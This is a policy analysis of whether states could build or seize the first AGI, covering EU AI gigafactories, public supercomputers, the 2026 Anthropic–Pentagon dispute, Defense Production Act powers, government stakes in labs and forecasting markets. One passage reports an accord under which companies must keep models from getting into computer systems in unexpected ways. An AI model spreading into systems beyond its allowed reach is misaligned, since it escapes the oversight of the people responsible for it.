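The EU wants its own large computing sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a competition for up to seven. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* in The Brussels Times. The combined €30 billion is about a twentieth of what the four largest American technology companies are investing in 2026 alone.

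Consortia of companies, public bodies and investors will build and run the sites. Eighteen member states and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the body responsible for Europe's shared supercomputers, will use public money mainly to buy computing time from these consortia. EuroHPC JU (2026) describes this public demand as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky for everyone else.

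The competition has two categories, medium and large sites. Agence Europe gives the chip numbers for medium sites. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the numbers for large sites as multiples of the chip count at Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, which has about 25,000.

| | Medium sites | Large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Chips in phase one | about 25,000 | up to about 50,000 |
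| Chips in phase two | at least 75,000 | at least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, both phases | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

At these maximums, the EU would pay €5 billion and the member states would match it. Much of that is not yet certain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed at about €1 billion, which is what the EU would pay for phase one of all seven projects.

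The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has slipped repeatedly. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that officials once expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025. An early call for interest drew 77 proposals for 60 locations, though the Commission had expected four or five. The formal competition was due to close on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that no bids had arrived by late October and that EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December. The lack of bids may mean little, since consortia seldom submit such large tenders early.

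EuroHPC JU then extended the deadline twice more. It gave bidders for the medium sites until February so that governments could finish their budget procedures, as its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. It later gave bidders for the large sites until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the November delay very regrettable and hoped that projects could start within a year. If the winners sign contracts in spring 2027 and take the permitted 18 months, the first sites will open in autumn 2028. That wait would be more than twice as long as the wait for Colossus 2's first chips.

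Governments also take part in some bids as owners. Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments alongside Banco Santander and Telefónica. In Italy, Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* describes a bid built around companies that the state controls or partly owns, including Poste Italiane, the energy company Eni and the defence company Leonardo. Some private companies are less keen. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a joint bid but has doubts about the economics.

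EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets strict limits on foreign influence. A company or public body under European control must lead each consortium, and all data must stay in the EU under the law of a member state. No similar rule can cover the chips. The Commission signed letters of intent to secure supplies from AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American companies. If the US government stopped new deliveries, a site would keep running but could not expand or upgrade to better chips.

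### One gigafactory against the frontier

EuroHPC JU measures the required capacity in H100-equivalents, so a large site can be converted directly into training compute. Using all 100,000 for 100 days at 40% utilisation gives:

**100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

That is about 70% of the compute used for Grok 4. If the largest private run keeps growing fivefold a year, it will use about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in autumn 2028, some 270 times the European figure. The European figure is also a high estimate, because the full 100,000 are required only in phase two.

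The number is a minimum, however, and EuroHPC JU expects bidders to install the newest chips available. A consortium with 100,000 Blackwell chips would have two and a half times the computing power. Even then, the private run would be more than 100 times as large.

As methods improve, a latecomer needs less compute to match an earlier model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this means effective compute at the frontier grows about 14-fold a year, so a 270-fold gap amounts to roughly two years. A large gigafactory at full size in autumn 2028 could therefore train a model about as good as the best of autumn 2026, provided its users knew the leaders' current methods.

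A gigafactory may never do a training run that requires one lab to keep every other customer out for more than three months. EuroHPC JU wants each site to serve researchers, public authorities and small companies at the same time, and the private owners will want to sell the rest of the capacity. Bidders are also allowed to split a gigafactory across several places. The alliance of Telia and Nokia plans sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, which spreads the demand for power but makes a single large run harder. The rules limit this problem somewhat by requiring at least one site in each project to reach gigafactory scale.

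European industrial users pay roughly twice as much for electricity as American ones, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems because chips cost far more than power. Doubling Colossus 2's electricity bill would add less than 10% to its yearly cost.

### Apertus and Britain's public computers

Public bodies in Switzerland have already finished a general language model, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule as for Falcon, its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the compute used for Grok 4.

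The Swiss team built Apertus so that others could inspect and reuse it. The team published the weights, the training code and what others need to reproduce the training data, and it respected website owners' requests to exclude their text. It also included more than 1,000 languages, among them Romansh, which few companies would choose to support. The state-run project succeeded by its own standards, but nobody involved presented it as an attempt to build AGI.

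Europe already has enough public computing to train many models like Apertus. JUPITER, the German supercomputer that EuroHPC JU uses as its benchmark, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents and could in principle repeat the Apertus run in about eight days. According to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful systems, and a second European machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is expected in 2027.

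Britain is building public computers on a similar scale. The government has committed £2 billion to a twentyfold expansion by 2030, and plans a £750 million national supercomputer for that year. Its main AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100 and draws roughly 5 MW. In 100 days it could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the compute used to train Apertus and a twenty-sixth of that used to train Grok 4. A group of British companies is using it to train an open-weight national model that was due in late 2026. The country's best-known lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that British official documents do not claim to seek parity with the frontier.

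### Pooling money and chips

Several governments together could afford much more. If Europe spent its €30 billion on one site, it would get something close to Colossus 2 as it was in June 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Such a site could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, 11 times as much as a single large gigafactory. But under the call, the money is expected to go to sites in at least seven member states, and a government that pays in presumably wants some of the investment in its own country.

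People who want one shared machine often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Particle accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments paid for them jointly. The phrase covers different projects, from open science or safety research to a full attempt at AGI. In 2024 the Commission was reportedly considering about €100 billion over five to seven years for CERN-style AI research, ten times the public money in the gigafactory competition.

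In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks the comparison with CERN fails on security. CERN does science with little military use and can work with rival powers, whereas frontier AI is a strategic asset that spies will try to steal. He proposes a partnership led by the United States, with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and companies including Nvidia, TSMC and the leading labs. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allies get work and access according to what they pay. He admits the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

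Belfield's case rests on cost. He expects each generation of models to need about ten times as much money as the previous one, and a cluster to cost about ten times as much as a training run on it. His estimates, in 2023 dollars, are:

| Generation | Final training run | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion |
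| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion |

The ranges are wide and the generations are approximate. The 100,000-chip cluster behind GPT-6 Astra would cost about $8 billion at Colossus 2's prices, slightly below his range for that generation. In 2024 he thought that a company spending hundreds of billions on a cluster would be "betting the company". Two years later, Amazon's investment for a single year is on that scale, so private companies have been able to invest more than he expected.

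He then ranks three ways of building advanced AI on seven criteria, with 1 as the best:

| Project | Legitimacy | Security | Safety | Avoids a race | Avoids conflict | Hard to misuse | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One national government | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| US-led allies | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The allied project ranks first on five criteria, mainly because several democratic governments would have to agree and because a surprise attack is harder to plan with many partners watching. These rankings are one scholar's judgements, offered as a contribution to an open debate, and they concern which project would be best. Feasibility matters most for predicting who will reach AGI first, and on feasibility he puts private labs ahead and his own proposal last.

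The allies would get less control than the name suggests. Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions and to consult or merely notify its partners, who could protest or leave. They would have some bargaining power, because ASML is Dutch and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. In theory they could withhold equipment and chips and start a project without the United States, which might slow the Americans. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China, and Belfield considers a project without the United States a distant second best.

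The plan has looked even harder to carry out since the 2025 change in American trade policy. It requires governments to trust the United States with the machine, the model and the final decision, but in June 2026 the United States cut off its allies' access to Anthropic's best models without warning.

### The limits of national capability

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state except the United States and China is credibly on the way to developing frontier AI independently. They rely partly on the Center for a New American Security's index of national AI programmes, in which about 70% of projects have a foreign partner and four-fifths of those partners are American. Governments that build their own data centres to avoid depending on American cloud companies usually end up depending on American chips instead.

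Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a leading model's training programme will cost $1–3 billion in late 2027, which the UAE or Germany could easily pay. They would struggle more to find experienced researchers. Of the Gulf and European states, the UAE is best placed, since it has cash, energy and a government that can decide quickly. But it would still need the US government to license several times as many chips for a state lab as it has so far allowed, and the lab would have to recruit researchers from the leading labs.

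Small states can buy useful AI capability without matching the frontier. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a government can run capable open-weight models for hospitals, ministries and power grids on its own computers for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs a few million, and a centre that tests foreign models costs tens of millions a year. If a foreign supplier withdraws its best model, the country can fall back on a weaker one.

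*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) adds reasons for public computing that are unrelated to national competition. Based on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, it finds that most public computing serves researchers, who can use it for safety work or science that no company would fund. Public computing can also give small companies an alternative to the large cloud providers. These benefits depend on how a programme is designed. Vouchers that start-ups spend at Amazon or Microsoft may mostly subsidise those companies, and a programme that tries to serve everyone may give each user too few chips to be useful.

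All of this assumes that coming second is tolerable. If the first AGI gave its owner a lasting military or economic lead, a public model two years behind would not protect anyone from that lead. Woodward and Rogoyski accept part of this objection, describing a trailing capability as "a floor, not parity". They compare sovereign AI with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, built because the United States could switch off GPS. Galileo came long after GPS and was still worth having. But a navigation satellite provides much the same service for many years, whereas a government that wants to stay two years behind the AI frontier has to pay for a much larger training run each time it replaces its model.

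## US government control over private labs in 2026

A state could have the first AGI without building its own data centres if it took control of a company that has access to them. The US government is better placed to do this than any other, because the leading labs are American. In 2026 it tried to dictate the terms on which one lab sold its models to the military, discussed buying shares in others, and set up a task force on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". It did not take over the development of any model.

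### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon excluded the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon AI contracts within 180 days, which would have removed both exclusions.

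Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defence work. They also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) and use the software without Anthropic's consent.

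Anthropic refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and he thought surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security.

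The Pentagon also had a reasonable argument. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, accept that Congress, the courts and the chain of command normally decide what the armed forces may do, not a supplier's contract. But on the day Hegseth announced the designation, OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement that it said respected much the same two limits. OpenAI relied on technical safeguards and on its own staff working beside government personnel, while Anthropic wanted prohibitions in the contract. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a company's insistence on enforcing them itself.

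By that Friday, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, Lawfare reported. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, and Hegseth gave the military six months to switch. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. They did not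 require any sign that Anthropic meant harm. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that they considered it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. Every lab trains and updates its own models, so the Pentagon could use much of this reasoning against any of them.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials support the request and warn that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court reverses the ruling, defence contractors may have to report where they use Claude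 and remove it from Pentagon work.

The designation doesn't affect Anthropic's sales to ordinary customers or its training runs. The company's revenue has kept growing, and its share sale in November was one of the largest ever. The Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity skills, but a government that shuts out a leading lab loses access to the technology it would want from a takeover.

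### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War to let the president direct industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes priority orders from the Act's broader powers. A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. The government often uses such orders, and one for Claude would only require Anthropic to serve the military before its other customers.

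The broader powers let the president make a company accept a contract, and let him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. The government used these powers during the Korean War to ration copper and aluminium. It has rarely used allocation since, so there are few court rulings on it.

The government's case under the Act depends heavily on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. If the Pentagon demanded the same Claude without the contract restrictions, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language slightly favours the government on this point.

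An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend. Lee and colleagues explain that training shapes how the whole model behaves, so removing the safeguards would produce a different system. Federal regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can override this. Courts are also sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague laws. Forcing a company to train a model against the company's values might violate its right to free speech, although lawyers disagree about whether training counts as speech. The government could answer that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, and that Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions for national security work.

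By the same reasoning, an order to train the first AGI would be legally weak, since a model that does not exist yet is plainly a new product. An order to hand over a finished model's weights, the parameters that make it work, is harder to judge. The weights already exist, but labs such as Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the weights themselves, so they could argue that weights are not a product they supply.

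A president could also try to seize a lab without relying on the Act. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Judges might rule differently in an AGI emergency, but the steel case would be the obvious precedent.

Even if an order's legality is doubtful, a court may not suspend it in time to protect the lab. Disobeying an order under the Defense Production Act is a crime, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. The judge's decision can take several days, during which officials could copy a model's weights. A later ruling could not undo what they had learned from the model.

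It is also uncertain whether these powers are still in force, because Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described DPA money going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, among other projects. But the government can fund a pipeline without compelling anyone, so the payments don't show whether it can still use the Act to compel companies. If the powers have lapsed, the president needs Congress to restore them, and Democrats will control both houses from January. In February two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy bipartisan support for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported.

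### Shares in labs and chipmakers

The government can also gain influence over companies by buying stakes in them. It has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest investment is up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Earlier administrations usually took stakes during wars or crises and with Congress's approval, but this one has not asked for Congress's approval.

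The US government may take stakes in AI labs next. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites press reports of preliminary talks between senior officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or part of the profits. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a public fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*). Around the start of October, Trump told Time magazine that he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

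A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $75 billion at the price investors paid in November. If the shares carried ordinary votes, the stake would give the government 5% of the vote. A 51% stake would be worth about $765 billion at the same price, close to half of the annual federal discretionary budget.

The Commerce Department has already sought majority control of a much smaller company, the battery start-up Pure Lithium. It asked for a 51% stake in July, rejected a counter-offer of 9.9%, and got nothing, according to the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*. The institute, which opposes such deals, doubts that any law authorised the request.

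A "golden share" would be much cheaper. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A similar share in an AI lab could let officials block a merger, a foreign data centre or the release of a model, but they could not use the veto to make the lab start a training run.

Officials can sometimes influence a company without owning any of it. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia during a scandal in November, and on 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reversed that decision within six days, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The government had no stake in Nvidia at the time, though Trump was reportedly considering one by early December. A stake in Nvidia could matter more than a 5% stake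 in a lab if officials used it to influence which customers got scarce chips first.

### Contracts and export rules

As a customer, the government can use a model on whatever terms it can negotiate. Several labs accepted the Pentagon's terms, but none gave the Pentagon control of their research. The government also has limited bargaining power over a lab with many other customers, as Anthropic has shown.

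Unlike contracts, export rules bind companies without their consent. The Commerce Department uses them to control foreign sales of advanced chips and, as its June order to Anthropic showed, foreign access to models. On 16 November it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Its effect will depend on enforcement. By May the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

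Export rules affect a lab's revenue, where it can build and how strong its foreign rivals are, but they do not determine what it trains in the United States. The table shows how much power each form of control gives the government.

| Form of control | What the government gets | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order under the DPA | First place in the queue for existing services | What to develop and sell |
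| Allocation under the DPA | Possibly chips, data centres and services on its own terms | Disputed, since courts have hardly tested it |
| Procurement | Use of a model on agreed terms | Research, release and other customers |
| Supply-chain designation | Power to exclude the company from defence work | Its business outside that work |
| Small equity stake | A share of the profits and a few votes | Almost everything |
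| Golden share | A veto over certain decisions | What to develop, within those limits |
| Export rules | Control over foreign sales of chips and some models | What to train and sell at home |

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and to have an independent board committee supervise that monitoring. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz (2026). The companies choose their own auditors, and the government gets no power to stop a training run.

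Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Fortune also lists Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office (*Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

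The Force's job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Reports of the announcement mention no budget, no deadline for a report and no new legal powers. Its members can still use the powers of their own offices. For example, Ferguson's commission can investigate a company, and Michael's department can decide whether to buy from it.

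The task force's most concrete result so far is a set of dates for carrying out the accord, which its members agreed with the six companies at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by the end of December each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and the companies should announce how they will keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards in place and aim to hold the first board committee meetings.

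The Justice Department's separate task force also has a coordinating role. Its work includes organising prosecutions, avoiding overlap between investigations and advising on legislation, according to National Law Review. Neither task force directs researchers or controls a model. The accord leaves both jobs to the companies, and the signatories that train frontier models are still private labs.

### What the midterm elections changed

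In November the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. They have promised to investigate Nvidia, chip exports and AI companies' safety incidents, and are likely to examine the government's existing shareholdings too. If officials have to explain those shareholdings under oath, the administration may be slower to buy a stake in a lab.

The new majorities in Congress seem more interested in regulating labs than in running them. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier model safety and finds some support in both parties for mandatory kill switches and even a ban on superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan is revising a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors. Trump can veto any of these bills, and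 the Democrats are well short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override him.

Such regulation could still make a later takeover easier. The government cannot step in at the right moment if it does not know how close a lab is to AGI, and the accord's auditors work for the companies. A law requiring labs to report their progress would give officials earlier warning.

### The arguments about nationalisation

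In March, while answering questions about OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, Altman said it had long seemed to him that a government project might be the better way to build AGI, but that such a project "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Futurism reported his remarks alongside a warning from Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, that AI companies would provoke nationalisation if they destroyed white-collar jobs and refused to help the military.

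Altman's forecast deserves some weight because he deals with the officials who would have to start such a project. But he also has a reason to make a takeover sound unlikely, since his company would lose its independence. The 5% public stake he suggested would give the public a share of the profits while leaving OpenAI's managers in charge.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to go much further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and another who resigned because he thought the labs were gambling with people's lives. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports, which would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously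 injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

Ackerman describes that threshold as permission to kill up to 50 people. This is unfair, because a limit on one regulator's power would not make smaller harms legal. His argument about secrecy is much better. Outsiders cannot check the labs' warnings or promises, and people who expect to profit from a dangerous product should not be the only judges of its risks.

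Inspections and a power to halt training would address the secrecy without nationalisation. Nationalisation would also remove the profit motive, but a government has its own reasons to take risks, including fear of China. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions than the company did. Nationalisation would make AI safer only if the officials in charge were more cautious than the managers they replaced.

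Writing for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer makes the opposite case. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright state ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (equity stakes and profit-sharing). He argues that markets find good ideas by letting many companies try different ones, while a government that owns part of the industry will choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with AI's risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

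This is a strong objection to merging the labs, since nobody yet knows the best route to AGI. It is weaker against a small stake, because owning 5% of OpenAI would not let officials choose its research methods. A small stake does risk favouritism, because a government that owns shares in one lab has a financial reason to give it contracts and permits, or to treat it leniently when something goes wrong. Banning stakes would not remove this problem, since the pressure on Nvidia's board shows that officials may favour particular managers even without shares.

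Kalash, who sees stakes and subsidies as nationalisation already under way, also cites India, where the government may take a small share of the AI company Sarvam in return for supporting it. He thinks companies may welcome a small public stake as political insurance, because it could harm them less than a breakup or strict regulation. To prevent such a bargain, he wants governments to rule out any exemption from competition, liability or safety law.

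Kalash is right that the state is getting more involved, and that governments can combine several weak forms of control. But his definition of nationalisation is too broad to help answer who builds AGI first, because much of the defence and energy industries would also count as partly nationalised. His escrow proposal could matter more than the share purchases. He suggests that a lab receiving public support might have to place essential model infrastructure with a third party, which would hold it in case the company fails. If that included the weights, the state could end up with a working model after a bankruptcy.

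### What a takeover would and would not transfer

If the government took over a lab, it would get the weights, the code and the records of past experiments. It would also get any chips the lab owned, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from companies such as Oracle and Amazon. The government would inherit the rental contracts, some of which those companies might be able to end.

The US government could apply the Defense Production Act directly to data centres. The Act's allocation power fits data centres better than models because it specifically covers facilities. That power would not extend to OpenAI's machines in Abu Dhabi, but most of the leading labs' largest sites are in the United States.

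If the government seized a lab, the staff could leave, and security checks might exclude many of the foreigners who wanted to stay. The lab would still have a good model, but could soon fall behind if it lost its best researchers. Chinese labs follow the frontier so closely that the seized model might keep its lead for less than a year.

Seizing a lab would also stop private investment in it, and investors would probably become wary of any lab that seemed likely to be next. The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and $1.5 trillion for Anthropic would be about as much as the annual discretionary budget. A court might accept a lower value if the threat of seizure had already driven the price down.

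Running Anthropic would cost the government far less than buying it. At its third-quarter rate, the lab spends about $20 billion a year on computing, a sixth of what a project would receive if it were given the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. The government would also have to pay the staff and replace the revenue from any customers who left, and costs would soon be much higher if the lab grew at the usual pace for frontier labs. Even so, a large state could afford to keep one lab running.

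These losses would matter less the later the takeover came. Before anyone has AGI, the government needs researchers to finish the work. Once a model can do nearly all intellectual work, it can do much of the departed staff's work too, if there are enough chips to run it. A government that cared mainly about holding AGI would therefore do better to wait until a lab was very close. But if it waited too long, the lab might release the model first, or someone might steal it.

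### When a lab would become state-run

The clearest sign of a state-run lab would be a law or order that let an agency choose what the lab trained next. Other strong evidence would be the government taking custody of the weights and requiring the company to get permission to use them, or officials replacing the lab's managers with people who took orders from the government.

A majority stake would not by itself make a lab state-run. A passive public fund could own 51% of Anthropic, for example, and leave Amodei and his colleagues in charge. A wartime order could also put officials in command of a lab that was still entirely privately owned.

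If government officials directed the final training run, a state-run project would have built the first AGI, even if it rented the chips and used a company's methods. If the government took over the lab only after that run, it would control only how the AGI was used. By early December 2026, no publicly known order or agreement had given the US government either kind of control over a frontier lab.

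## Forecasts of who gets there first, and what they depend on

Most people who have published forecasts expect a private lab to build AGI first. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gave a for-profit corporation an 87% chance and a government project 11%. The most careful study puts the US government's chance at 34% if AGI arrives in the United States by 2035. Any such forecast depends heavily on when AGI arrives and how much computing it takes.

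### A private American lab against a Chinese national effort

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how superhuman AI might arrive. In this scenario, the leading American developer is OpenBrain, a fictional company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. OpenBrain decides what to train and builds its own data centres, while the government is first a customer and later helps to guard the models. In China, the leadership starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers there gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, another fictional company, and more than 80% of new chips go to one guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

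In the scenario, centralisation helps China but can't make up for its shortage of chips. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI computing power, but that is only 10% of the world's total, half of OpenBrain's share. DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain partly by stealing one of its models.

In the scenario "AI 2027", American officials first discuss nationalising OpenBrain, a private lab, in February 2027, after seeing its model hack almost as well as the best humans. The president's advisers warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he only tightens security. OpenBrain builds the first AGI and announces it in July. In August officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

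As of December 2026, the American half of Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario looks closer to reality than the Chinese half. They gave the fictional lab OpenBrain $35 billion of revenue for 2026, and Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months. Beijing, however, has not merged its labs, and it plans to spread chips over many sites.

In July 2025 the authors pushed back by a year and a half their median forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a top engineer's programming work faster and more cheaply. In November they added that, when they published, 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later. Neither update changes the roles of the companies and governments, but a slower schedule could change them. The authors think AI might advance up to five times more slowly than in their account of 2027. At that pace, the five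 months between the first talk of nationalisation and the announcement of AGI would become about two years, long enough for Congress to pass a law.

### Questions on forecasting platforms

The public forecasting question that most directly addresses a state project is one that Metaculus opened in 2021, on whether the first AGI will come from a group that is "part of a government project". The forecast was 10% in October 2024, with 90 forecasters, and had barely moved by July 2026, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the growth in private spending. In July 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), gave governments a 15% chance and for-profit companies 76%.

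More questions concern a government takeover. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers the period before 2029. On Kalshi, where traders bet real money, a market pays out if the government has "taken operational control of any private AI company or project" before 2030, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*. Octagon AI reported that the price implied a 37% chance in March 2026 and 40% in June. Manifold, where people bet play money, has hosted *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* and a broader question, *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*.

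| Platform | What counts as yes | Date | Participants | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The group that develops the first AGI is part of a government project | July 2026 | 90 in October 2024 | 11% |
| Metaculus | The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | June 2026 | 82 in November 2025 | 23% |
| Kalshi, via Octagon AI | The US government has operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | June 2026 | Not given | 40% |
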